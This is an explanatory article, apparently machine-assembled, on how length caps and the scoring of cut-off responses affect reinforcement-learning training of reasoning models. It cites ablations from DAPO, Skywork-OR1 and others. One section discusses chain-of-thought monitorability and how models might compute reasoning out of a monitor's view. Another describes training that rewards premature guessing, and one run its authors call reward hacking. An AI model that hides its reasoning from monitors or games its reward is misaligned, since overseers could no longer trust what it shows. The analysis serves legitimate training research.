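# How generation caps and truncation handling shape what reasoning models learn

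## Why reasoning models are trained with a length limit

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Most of the working goes in a thinking block, a marked part of the response that can run to thousands of tokens (word fragments) on a hard problem. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, and they set a maximum length for the responses that the model writes during training. When a response reaches the maximum, generation stops, even if the model has not arrived at an answer. The developer then has to decide how to score the unfinished response, and that decision affects what the model learns.

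### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert gives an example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models from feedback. The model must find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. It lists the primes, adds them and puts 77 in a box, and a short script compares the boxed number with the stored answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, unit tests check the model's code by running it on inputs with known outputs.

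In each training cycle, the model writes several responses, called rollouts, to each problem, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the successful ones more likely. The model then returns to the same problems, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. The working in a rollout is not scored itself and affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

Many published runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The score is the advantage:

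advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Every token in the rollout shares the same advantage (*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, 2026), so a correct line of algebra in a failing rollout becomes less likely along with the error that made it fail.

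If three of eight rollouts on a problem succeed, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one succeeds, the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the advantages in groups where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this as a bias towards very easy and very hard problems. Scoring a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, as they do when a tight cap makes them all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing.

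### Why rollouts need a cap

The model ends a response by emitting an end-of-sequence token, so the length of a rollout depends on the behaviour being trained, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The generation cap is the maximum number of tokens a rollout may contain.

Reasoning models are trained with a length limit partly to save memory. The software that generates text stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished response, so a long response leaves less memory for the others. *Seer* (2025), which presents a system for faster rollouts, describes very long requests that stall when memory runs short, which delays them further.

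A long response delays the whole batch in many training systems because they are synchronous, updating the weights only after every response has finished. Response lengths vary widely. In *APRIL* (2025), more than half of responses ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran close to the limit of 32,768. *Seer* reports that the long tail of responses takes nearly half of all generation time in some cases. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that 30–80% of generation time goes to the last eight or fewer sequences, each longer than 40,000 tokens, while most of the hardware sits idle. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measured throughput per processor falling from 13.71 to 0.11 trillion operations per second near the end of a batch of 128 responses with a 16K-token setting.

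Better scheduling recovers some of this lost time. *TAILROLL* (2026) separates idle time caused by uneven placement of requests from time spent waiting for the longest response. Moving other work out of the way can shorten that wait but not remove it. *DARTS* (2026) describes partial rollouts, in which the system pauses an unfinished response and resumes it in a later round. Some of the text then comes from an older version of the model. A cap is cruder than scheduling, but it sets a firm limit on the wait.

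Some responses would never end without a limit. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that most of the reasoning models it tested fall into endless loops of repeated numbers or statements. Looping had become less severe as instruction-tuned models improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes its return with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking. When *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit in its tests from 32K to 64K tokens, the share of cut-off responses barely changed, so most responses that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one.

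Training can also push length upwards on its own. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so each token in a long failing response is penalized less than in a short one. *DAPO* (2025), an openly documented training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, links this averaging to an unhealthy growth in length, and notes that excessively long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained models on legal and financial questions, responses grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 under a cap of 5,000, and by the end the cap was cutting off 35% to 96% of them. Length can also fall during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), it shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, though it exploded when the researchers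 removed a length penalty from their own method.

### What a cut-off response is worth

A response cut off at the length cap normally scores as wrong because it is missing the final answer, which the checker uses to grade it. The prompts in *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are typical in requiring the model to put its answer in a box on the last line. Yang and colleagues capped rollouts at 3,072 tokens because of limited computing power, and they observe that the checker cannot reliably reward a cut-off response even when its partial reasoning is useful. About a tenth of rollouts hit the cap early in training, and the share then fell quickly as the model adapted to the limit.

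In the example of eight rollouts, suppose that one of the five failures was on course for the right answer when the cap stopped it. With more room, it would have earned an advantage of +1. Instead it gets −0.77, and the update makes every step of its reasoning less likely. *DAPO* calls this reward noise, because sound reasoning is penalized only for its length. Verma calls the truncated rollout "a plumbing artifact, not a verdict". The penalty is also useful, however. *Cliff* (2026), which studies a different way of assigning credit, observes that GRPO almost always gives overlong rollouts a negative advantage and that this holds length down. Its own method deliberately keeps a penalty for them.

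Developers have several treatments to choose from:

- A failing reward counts the cut-off response as a wrong answer; *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) states the rule as 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for everything else.
- Overlong filtering, also called masking, leaves the cut-off response out of the training loss, so that the update neither rewards nor punishes it.
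- A soft overlong penalty is a deduction that grows as the response approaches the cap.
- A length penalty favours shorter responses in general, including those that come nowhere near the cap.
- A forced ending closes the thinking block from outside and makes the model answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

### Training caps, evaluation caps and thinking budgets

The generation cap used in training affects the model's weights, while an evaluation cap, which a tester sets when measuring a finished model, affects only the score. The two caps often differ. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained with a cap of 3,072 tokens and tested with one of 8,192. A thinking budget limits only the thinking block. A developer or user sets it when the model is in use, and it is usually enforced with a forced ending. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*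 (2026) makes a similar distinction between training for efficiency, which changes the reasoning a model produces, and a budget, which controls how much of that reasoning the model keeps before answering.

A tight evaluation cap can make a capable model look incompetent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set, varying only the cap.

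| Evaluation cap (tokens) | Correct answers | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens turned no wrong answer into a right one. A separate run with the thinking block switched on scored 8.4% at a cap of 256 tokens, because the reasoning left no tokens for an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* therefore recommends that testers publish the cap, the spread of actual response lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap, and the stopping conditions.

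Caps distort comparisons most when one model writes more than the other. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) limited Phi-4-reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.23% to 53.48%. The ordinary Phi-4, which averages about 379 tokens, scored 78.92%. In competitive programming, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models trailed DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model at shorter lengths and overtook them at larger budgets.

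A cap can even make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on familiar logical operators and on made-up ones. Under a 256-token limit, GPT-4o scored 98% on a familiar operator and 44% on a made-up one, but only because the problems with the made-up operator drew longer responses. In the main results, it solved all of those problems.

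Reinforcement learning changes response length, so a fixed evaluation cap can bias the measured effect of training in either direction. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO lengthened responses so much that a 4,352-token cap cut off 20–55% of them on unfamiliar problems, and the paper drew no conclusions from those scores. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training instead reduced the share of responses cut off at a 32K limit from 22.55% to 6.54%. Part of any resulting score gain may come from finishing more often rather than reasoning better. But truncation does not explain every low score, since accuracy still declined for the models with the longest outputs in the 64K test described earlier.

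### Faithfulness, monitorability and premature conclusions

Accuracy matters, but so does the reasoning itself, which developers and safety researchers read to find out why a model acted as it did. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Researchers cannot fully observe this directly, so they test it indirectly. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) have a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its reasoning. They measure how much the reasoning improves prediction accuracy, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the reasoning has provided 10 of the possible 40 percentage points, for a score of 25%.

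Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect what influenced the model's behaviour. In a common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, check whether the answer changes, and ask a monitor to detect the hint's influence from the reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, multiply the rate at which the monitor correctly detects influence by the rate at which it correctly reports none, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Their verbal definition, however, requires the reasoning to "faithfully" reflect internal computation, which conflates monitorability with faithfulness.

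In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to treat the two properties separately. In a study of software vulnerabilities, they found an internal direction associated with a stated reasoning step. Removing it changed some verdicts, which is partial evidence of faithfulness. But a jury of three language models labelled only 42% of the analyses correctly, even with the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Length pressure could also affect one property without affecting the other, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues report roughly that pattern.

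A premature conclusion is a final answer that the model gives before it has done the reasoning needed to support it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compares the probability that the model would be right if it stopped now with the probability that it would be right if it continued. Stopping loses accuracy when the second probability is higher. This comparison doesn't detect lucky guesses or remembered answers, which can be correct without any reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why this limitation matters. A small model trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, had stopped writing out its reasoning. When prompted to show its working, it solved 59% of problems, while a model that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98%. The first model's reasoning also contained far more flaws.

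### Reasoning that moves and reasoning that disappears

A model with shorter thinking blocks may still be reasoning out of view. This can take the form of displaced reasoning, which the model writes outside the thinking block, for example in the final answer. Displaced reasoning is visible in the full response and included in a count of all tokens. A cap on the entire rollout gives a model no reason to move its reasoning, though a penalty on the thinking block alone might give it one.

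Unwritten computation is work that a network does in its activations, the internal numerical states behind each token, without writing it in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard Transformer architecture limits this work, because information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, but the steps of an easier task may not. The paper also warns that a length penalty might lead a model to shortcut important reasoning steps.

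*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped an unmodified 4-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens, and its average score fell from 62.4 to 31.9. Versions trained to be brief used about the same number of tokens but scored 61.0 and 62.3, so training did more than cut the text short. The central question about length pressure is whether it teaches models to reason better or only to write less. Accuracy alone cannot answer this, because the trained versions may have learned to leave out redundant steps, or they may have stopped writing down steps that they still compute.

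## What each treatment of cut-off answers rewards

A model that writes less may have dropped redundant steps or learned to answer before it is ready. The training objective cannot show which has happened, but it does determine which of these raises the reward, depending on how the developer scores cut-off responses.

### Finishing more often or reasoning better

Skywork-OR1 is a family of open reasoning models from the Chinese company Kunlun. The developers began training one of them with a cap of 8K tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses at first, and they gave every truncated output a reward of 0. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show that the expected reward on a problem is then a product:

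expected reward = probability of finishing within the cap × accuracy among finished responses

A response gets a reward of 1 only if it finishes and is correct, so the expected reward is the probability that it does both. A model can increase this probability by finishing more often or by reasoning better within the limit.

The share of responses a model finishes and its accuracy on those responses can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses to a problem and gets 70% of the finished ones right, for an expected reward of 0.42. If it learns to finish 80% of the time but its accuracy on finished responses drops to 60%, the expected reward rises to 0.48. He et al. saw this pattern early in their run, where overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished responses fell.

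The product applies to each problem separately, and the run maximizes the average of the products. This matters because some problems take much longer responses than others. Suppose the model finishes a hard problem 20% of the time and is right in half of those cases, for a reward of 0.1. Perfect accuracy on the finished responses would only double the reward, while finishing every time at the old accuracy would multiply it by five. A cap therefore creates the largest incentive to shorten on the problems where the model currently writes the most, which are often the ones that need the most work.

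### One group under three masking rules

The decomposition describes an average over many samples, while GRPO works with small groups. For example, a group of eight rollouts for one problem might include three that are correct, two that finish with a wrong answer and three that reach the cap. Correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the advantages under 0/1 rewards. If k of G rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has −√(k/(G − k)).

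He and colleagues compared three rules for the truncated outputs:

- No-Adv-Mask treats them as ordinary failures.
- Adv-Mask-After computes the mean and standard deviation from all eight rewards, and only afterwards sets the advantages of the truncated outputs to 0.
- Adv-Mask-Before removes the truncated outputs before it computes the mean and standard deviation, and also gives them an advantage of 0.

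| Rule | Mean reward used as baseline | Correct (3) | Finished but wrong (2) | Truncated (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Adv-Mask | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Adv-Mask-After | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Adv-Mask-Before | 0.6 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

Both masking rules count as overlong filtering, but they reward different things. Without masking (No-Adv-Mask), the advantages of the five finished responses add up to +2.32 and those of the truncated ones to −2.32, so the update shifts probability from truncated responses to finished ones. Under Adv-Mask-After, the advantages of the finished responses still add up to +2.32. The update doesn't penalise truncation directly, but making finished responses more likely makes the rest less likely, because probabilities sum to one. Under Adv-Mask-Before, the advantages of the finished responses add up to zero, so the update favours right answers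 over wrong ones without rewarding the model for finishing.

The same result follows from the product formula. Write p for the probability of finishing and a for the accuracy among finished responses. If the group is large and the division by the standard deviation is set aside, a small training step improves the following quantity:

- No-Adv-Mask: p × (change in a) + a × (change in p)
- Adv-Mask-After: p × (change in a) + a(1 − p) × (change in p)
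- Adv-Mask-Before: p × (change in a)

With the proportions in the group of eight, p is 0.625 and a is 0.6, so the weight on finishing is 0.6 without masking, 0.225 under Adv-Mask-After and zero under Adv-Mask-Before. Under Adv-Mask-After, the incentive to finish shrinks as truncation becomes rarer. If the cap cuts off 90% of responses, 90% of the original incentive remains.

Adv-Mask-Before also discards more data. If only the three correct rollouts had finished, it would give them all zero advantage, while the other two rules would still reinforce them.

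### When a guess beats running out of room

When a rollout nears the cap without reaching a conclusion, the model can keep reasoning until generation stops or guess an answer that is right with probability g. If the group's mean and standard deviation are held fixed, the expected advantage of the guess is (g − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

| Rule | Truncated | Guess, g = 0.1 | Guess, g = 0.5 | Guess, g = 0.8 | Guess beats truncation if |
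|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Adv-Mask | −0.77 | −0.57 | +0.26 | +0.88 | g > 0 |
| Adv-Mask-After | 0 | −0.57 | +0.26 | +0.88 | g > 0.375 |
| Adv-Mask-Before | 0 | −1.02 | −0.20 | +0.41 | g > 0.6 |

Without masking, any guess with some chance of being right is better than being cut off. A guess with a 10% chance of being right (g = 0.1) still has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely, but the update reduces the probability of truncation more. Only the gap between the two outcomes' advantages matters, because adding a constant to every advantage does not change the average direction of the update.

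With masking, the update reinforces a guess on average only if g, its chance of being correct, exceeds the baseline. It penalizes weaker guesses on average but not cut-off answers, so running out of room can be safer than answering. The thresholds are lower on harder problems. Where only one rollout in eight succeeds, Adv-Mask-After favours any guess with more than a 12.5% chance of being correct. Masking therefore discourages weak guesses most on problems that the model usually solves.

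Holding the group's statistics fixed is a simplification, since a guess would change them. Replacing one truncated output with the guess and rescoring the group changes the thresholds to about 0.44 and 0.59. Without masking, guessing is still better for any positive g.

This is derived from the scoring rules, not from measurements of what models do. It also assumes that the model can tell when the cap is near. Models usually have no token counter, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen a behaviour that already appears in some rollouts. A model that judges its position poorly might instead learn to finish somewhat earlier on all rollouts, even those in no danger of truncation.

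Examinations without negative marking create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" has a strictly lower expected score than the best available guess. A truncated output that scores 0 is in the same position as "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave abstention its own reward in RLVR, and found that a moderate value reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. Masking acts somewhat like an abstention reward. A response whose reward equals the baseline gets an advantage of 0, so Adv-Mask-After in effect values each truncated output at 0.375 and Adv-Mask-Before at 0.6. The comparison is limited because a user can act on "I don't know" but can do little with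 reasoning that stops in mid-sentence. A forced ending avoids having to choose a value for truncated outputs by extracting an answer whether or not the reasoning had reached one.

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence that checkers reward guesses. They collected rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models on math problems, kept the first 90% of each thinking block, and sampled new continuations from that point. For short, correct rollouts on the hardest problems, the continuations were right only 74% of the time on average. The shorter the original rollout, the less reliably its continuations reached the same outcome. Some of the drop is a selection effect, because rollouts chosen for being correct will include lucky ones even when the reasoning is decent. The experiment shows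 that a correct-answer reward can reinforce a guess, but because these rollouts were short and not pressed against a cap, it doesn't show that caps produce guesses.

The same paper addresses the problem by replacing each rollout's score with the average score of eight continuations, which roughly doubles the compute needed for generation. An answer that was right by luck then gets a low reward. When a rollout with a wrong final answer earns a positive advantage because its reasoning usually leads to the right one, the method substitutes a correct continuation before training. Qian and colleagues leave lucky guesses unchanged so that the low reward discourages premature guessing.

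### A penalty that starts before the cap

*DAPO* proposes a soft overlong penalty in place of an abrupt change at the cap. Its cap is 20,480 tokens, and the deduction starts 4,096 tokens earlier:

- up to 16,384 tokens, there is no deduction;
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, the deduction is (length − 16,384) ÷ 4,096;
- beyond 20,480 tokens, the deduction is 1.

The system subtracts this from a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

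| Length (tokens) | Right answer | Wrong answer or none |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

A wrong answer well inside the limit therefore scores −1 and a truncated output scores −2, whereas both score the same under the plain failing reward. If the five finished responses in the group of eight all end before 16,384 tokens, the advantages become +1.23 for correct responses, −0.28 for wrong ones and −1.04 for truncated ones, so wrong answers are now penalized much less than truncated ones.

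How much a guess gains over truncation depends on when it comes. A guess on the last available token takes the full deduction, so its expected reward is only 2g higher than truncation's. At 16,384 tokens, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores a full point more than truncation. Between those lengths, each additional 1,000 tokens of reasoning lowers the reward by about 0.24, and a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one. Continuing therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of being right by more than about 12 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. Below 16,384 tokens, there is no deduction for extra reasoning.

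The penalty can also reinforce wrong answers. If five rollouts in a group finish early with wrong answers and three are cut off, the plain failing reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. The soft penalty gives the five finished answers an advantage of +0.77 just because they ended. *DAPO* avoids this because it discards groups in which all or none of the rollouts are correct and samples more problems to replace them. A developer who uses the penalty without that filter would reinforce the wrong answers in such a group. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents how to run the method in the training library verl, lets the developer filter on accuracy or on the reward itself, but a filter on the penalized reward would keep this group because its rewards differ.

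A correct answer can also receive a negative advantage. If six rollouts are correct and short, one is wrong and short, and one is correct at 18,432 tokens, the long answer scores 0.5 against a group mean of about 0.69. Its advantage is −0.28, so the update makes its reasoning less likely. The soft penalty reduces the problem of punishing sound reasoning for its length but does not remove it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, object to hard truncation on similar grounds, because it scores a long correct exploration the same as an error. Their method, LASER, separates the target length from the cap. For instance, generation can run to 16,384 tokens, and a correct response shorter than 4,096 gets a bonus of 0.5 on top of the usual 1. Wrong answers score −0.5 at any length. A long correct answer still gets the full 1,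 but the bonus creates an incentive to stop early. If a model has a chance g of being right when it stops inside the target and a chance h when it continues past it, the expected rewards are 2g − 0.5 and 1.5h − 0.5. Stopping early therefore has the higher expected reward whenever g is more than three quarters of h. For example, a model that would be right 80% of the time after longer reasoning gets the same expected reward by answering early and being right 60% of the time.

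### How averaging changes the weight of long failures

How strongly the update acts on a truncated output depends on both its advantage and how the loss combines responses of different lengths. The original GRPO loss gives each response equal weight, while *DAPO* and Skywork-OR1 average over all tokens together, so a long response counts for more.

Suppose that in the group of eight the correct responses are 2,000 tokens long, the wrong ones 4,000, and the truncated ones 8,000. Under per-response averaging, the truncated outputs carry three eighths of the total weight, and each of their tokens has a quarter of the weight of a token in a correct response. Under per-token averaging, they carry 24,000 of the 38,000 tokens, or 63% of the weight. Once the weights are multiplied by the advantages, the total push against failures is 3.2 times the push in favour of successes. Huang and colleagues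 derive the general result that this ratio equals the average length of the failures divided by the average length of the successes. Truncated outputs are always as long as the cap allows, so a developer who counts them as failures and averages over tokens penalizes truncation heavily, even though the advantages alone don't show it.

In this example, masking truncated outputs from the loss under Adv-Mask-After reverses the balance, making the push toward successes 1.25 times the push against the remaining failures.

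Per-response averaging has the opposite fault. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that it favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the incorrect ones. They argue that this bias causes part of the growth in response length during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation. Without the division by the standard deviation, the group of eight would have advantages of +0.625 and −0.375.

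Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees about its direction but describes its effect in GRPO as modest, because the contributions of successes and failures roughly balance within each step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that computes and clips its correction for whole responses instead of single tokens. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging and found that neither was better in general. Per-token averaging did better with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where response lengths varied more, and per-response averaging did better with Qwen3-1.7B, where failures were longer than successes by a wider margin. Their own rule averages over tokens separately within the successes and within the failures, then weights each average by the number of responses in its group, so that the two sides balance whatever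 their lengths.

Counting truncated outputs as failures can impose a mild penalty per token or a dominant one, depending on a line of code that many papers mention only briefly. The rule alone therefore does not fully describe a training run.

### The dispute over masking

*DAPO* argues for masking cut-off answers because penalizing sound reasoning only for its length can give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. Masking at least avoids this by leaving the response out of the loss.

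The pseudonymous practitioner kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that masking cut-off responses is a serious mistake. Users of the finished model see whatever it produces, up to some maximum length, including overlong responses. A training run that masks those responses optimizes only a selected part of the model's behaviour and gives the model no reason to avoid the rest: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." Because harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, masking also removes more of the evidence about them.

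kalomaze also objects to a remark in verl's documentation. It explains that most of the *DAPO* experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it was "somehow overlapping" with the soft penalty. In kalomaze's view the two do not overlap at all, because the penalty changes which responses score well and the mask does not. If both are active, the penalty might shorten responses until the mask hardly ever applies, and kalomaze accepts this as the best case for combining them. But many public implementations keep the mask and leave out the penalty.

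The claim that masking leaves no pressure to finish holds for Adv-Mask-Before, where the arithmetic gives an incentive of exactly zero. It is too strong for Adv-Mask-After, which is how kalomaze describes the masking in *DAPO*. There, kalomaze objects to a double bias, in which the truncated outputs lower the baseline for the other responses and the update then ignores them. But the lowered baseline also gives the finished responses a positive total advantage, which creates whatever pressure to finish remains.

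Much of the disagreement depends on whether the cut-off responses would have been correct with more room. If users will give the model that room, a fair reward for a cut-off response is the probability that it would have been correct. Counting it as a failure gives it a reward of 0, which suits a response stuck in a loop but is too low for one that was a few lines from the answer. Adv-Mask-After treats it as if it had earned the group's mean reward, which is too high for the looping response and may still be too low for the nearly finished one. If users will impose the same cap as the developer, a cut-off response is useless to them however good its reasoning, and kalomaze's position is the stronger one. The alternatives kalomaze accepts include counting truncated outputs as failures, using the soft penalty alone, and first training the model on shorter examples.

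A developer can also let some of the long responses continue. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *DUET* that aggressive truncation "rewards the policy for committing to its first guess", and that dropping unfinished rollouts biases learning towards problems the model already solves. Their system sets a threshold at a high percentile of recent response lengths, such as the 80th. When a rollout passes the threshold without a recognizable answer, the system usually abandons and masks it, but with a small probability lets it continue. The rollouts that continue get extra weight to stand in for the abandoned ones, so if one in ten continues, each counts ten times.

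On average, this correction recovers the update that letting every rollout continue would have produced, but with more noise. The proof assumes a baseline that does not depend on the rollouts. GRPO's group mean does depend on them, so in practice the correction is approximate. The correction also works only up to the outer limit that every run still needs, which was 3,072 tokens in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The trainer must still choose how to score responses that reach that limit.

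## Training runs that compared penalising and ignoring cut-off answers

The training objective shows which behaviour each scoring rule rewards, but not how strongly a model responds to it. Several teams have measured this with ablations, training the same model more than once with one part of the method changed. Overlong filtering raised accuracy in some of these runs, made no difference in others, and sometimes let truncation increase. The ablations measured accuracy, response length and the share of truncated outputs, but not faithfulness, which is whether the model's stated reasoning produced its answer.

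Most of the comparisons use AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. One is worth 3.3 percentage points, so testers average over many attempts at each problem.

### Separating the gains in DAPO

*DAPO* reports the largest measured gain from filtering. It starts from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model trained to predict text, with no further training in long reasoning. It samples 16 rollouts per problem under a cap of 20,480 tokens, adds techniques one by one, and tests each version on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem.

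| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + a looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over all tokens | 42 |
| + discarding groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, so each gain depends on what was already in place. Filtering scored 6 points higher than a failing reward under otherwise plain GRPO. The soft penalty then added 3 points to a system that already had filtering. No row has the penalty without the filter, so the table cannot show whether their benefits overlap. Had the developers added the penalty first, it might have produced most of the 6-point gain and left little for the filter to add.

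The filter was also added before the switch to per-token averaging, which gives long failures more weight, so filtering may have a different effect in the final system.

Sampling noise also makes the smaller gain less certain. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts. The difference between two such scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The gain from filtering is much larger than that, but the gain from the soft penalty is less than twice that standard deviation, and repeating the training would add more variation.

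The table also seems to conflict with a note in verl's documentation, quoted by kalomaze, that the best *DAPO* run did not use filtering. If the note is right, the table attributes part of the score of 50 to a technique that the run did not use.

### Leaving truncated outputs out of the baseline

He et al. isolated the effect of how truncated outputs are treated more cleanly. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model, meaning a small model trained to imitate a larger one's long reasoning. Its responses to AIME problems averaged about 12,500 tokens, so an 8K cap cut off many of them from the start of training.

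In the main run, the cap initially cut off about 40% of responses. Nearly all of the improvement in the first 100 steps came from a sharp drop in that share. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the same steps, then began to recover slowly.

This pattern has two possible explanations, which training curves cannot separate. The model may be answering before it is ready, which would make it finish more often and be wrong more often. The pattern can also come from a change in which responses finish. In the earlier example, a model went from finishing 60% of its responses with 70% accuracy to finishing 80% with 60% accuracy. Those figures would result if the original 60% stayed as accurate as before and the newly finished 20% were right 30% of the time. The newly finished responses used to score zero, and they probably include harder problems and weaker attempts.

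He and colleagues then repeated this first stage of training with each of the three masking rules, using 16 rollouts per problem.

| Rule | Share truncated | Accuracy among finished responses | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Adv-Mask (failing reward) | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Adv-Mask-After (masked, but counted in the baseline) | Fell more slowly | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
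| Adv-Mask-Before (left out of loss and baseline) | Rose | Rose | Fell |

This order matches the incentives to finish that the objective creates. He and colleagues call the outcome under Adv-Mask-Before "a form of reward hacking", but the model was improving what the rule rewards. If longer reasoning makes finished answers more accurate, and unfinished answers are not penalised, then training favours longer reasoning even as more responses hit the cap.

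All three versions reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when tested with a 32K limit, which rarely cuts anything off. The higher accuracy among finished responses under Adv-Mask-Before therefore brought no gain when every version had room to finish. He and colleagues suggest that the growing number of masked responses left too few examples to learn from. They kept the failing reward for cut-off answers because it saved tokens. In the main run, it cut the average AIME response to about 5,400 tokens with little change in accuracy at 32K, and responses grew longer and more accurate when later stages raised the cap. The tie at 32K is limited evidence because it comes from one set of 30 problems and only the first stage of training.

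In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is derived from. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline instead of comparing a rollout with others for the same problem. A developer who filters truncated outputs must therefore decide whether to hide them from the critic as well as from the model itself (the actor).

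A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict their average reward. To calculate this average, multiply each finished response's reward by its probability, add the results, and divide by the probability of finishing. Making one finished response more likely raises both the sum and the probability of finishing, so the average changes in proportion to that response's reward minus the average. This difference is the advantage that the critic supplies. Zhou and colleagues conclude that filtering unfinished responses out of both networks' training teaches the model to maximize reward among finished responses, with no direct incentive to finish.

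A critic that sees every response predicts a lower average when truncated outputs score badly. If p is the probability of finishing, the finished responses then have an average advantage of:

(1 − p) × (average reward when finished − average reward when truncated)

If truncated outputs score 0 and finished ones score 0 or 1, this is the same weight on finishing as under Adv-Mask-After.

Zhou and colleagues tested the options on programming problems with graded scores and a cap of 32,768 tokens. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 347 solutions by a larger model and then trained it with PPO:

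- Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
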